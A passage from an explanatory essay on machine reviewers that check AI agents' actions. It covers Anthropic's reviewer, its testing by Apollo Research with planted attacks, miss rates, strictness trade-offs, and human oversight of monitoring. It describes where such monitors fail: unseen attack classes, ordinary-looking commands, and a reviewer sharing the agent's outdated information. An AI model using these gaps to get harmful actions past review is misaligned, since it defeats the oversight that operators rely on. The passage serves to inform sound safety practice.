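Anyone who changes the reviewer should repeat the test. Anthropic hired a safety company, Apollo Research, to look for dangerous actions that the reviewer would miss, and then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. The change was worthwhile, since the miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. But a user who had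 relied on the old version to stop a particular kind of action might have lost that protection without knowing.

Somebody also has to decide how cautious the reviewer should be. A stricter setting stops more harmful actions but also more harmless ones. If the reviewer interrupts too much work, users may turn it off, as many did with the permission prompts. The right setting depends on how serious a mistake would be, which a software supplier can't know for every customer.

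Using a machine reviewer does not have to lead to an endless chain of reviewers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who oversees individual outputs as they appear from those who monitor a system's performance over weeks and can retrain or redesign it. The machine reviewer can do much of the first job, while people do the second by studying test results, blocks that users overturned, and incidents the reviewer failed to prevent. These people have time to think and don't have to watch for rare events while doing other work.

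Some decisions should probably still go straight to a person. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice can still hold even though the testers in Anthropic's own test did badly, because someone checking one important change to a system they know has more time, more knowledge and more to lose than a tester looking at a fiftieth routine prompt.

Even regular tests can miss dangers, because people can plant only the ones they have thought of. A reviewer that stops every known kind of harmful command might still pass an order to switch to a clogged exchanger, because the command is ordinary. To catch the error, the reviewer would need to know the exchanger's condition, and it may get that information from the same outdated log entry the agent relied on.
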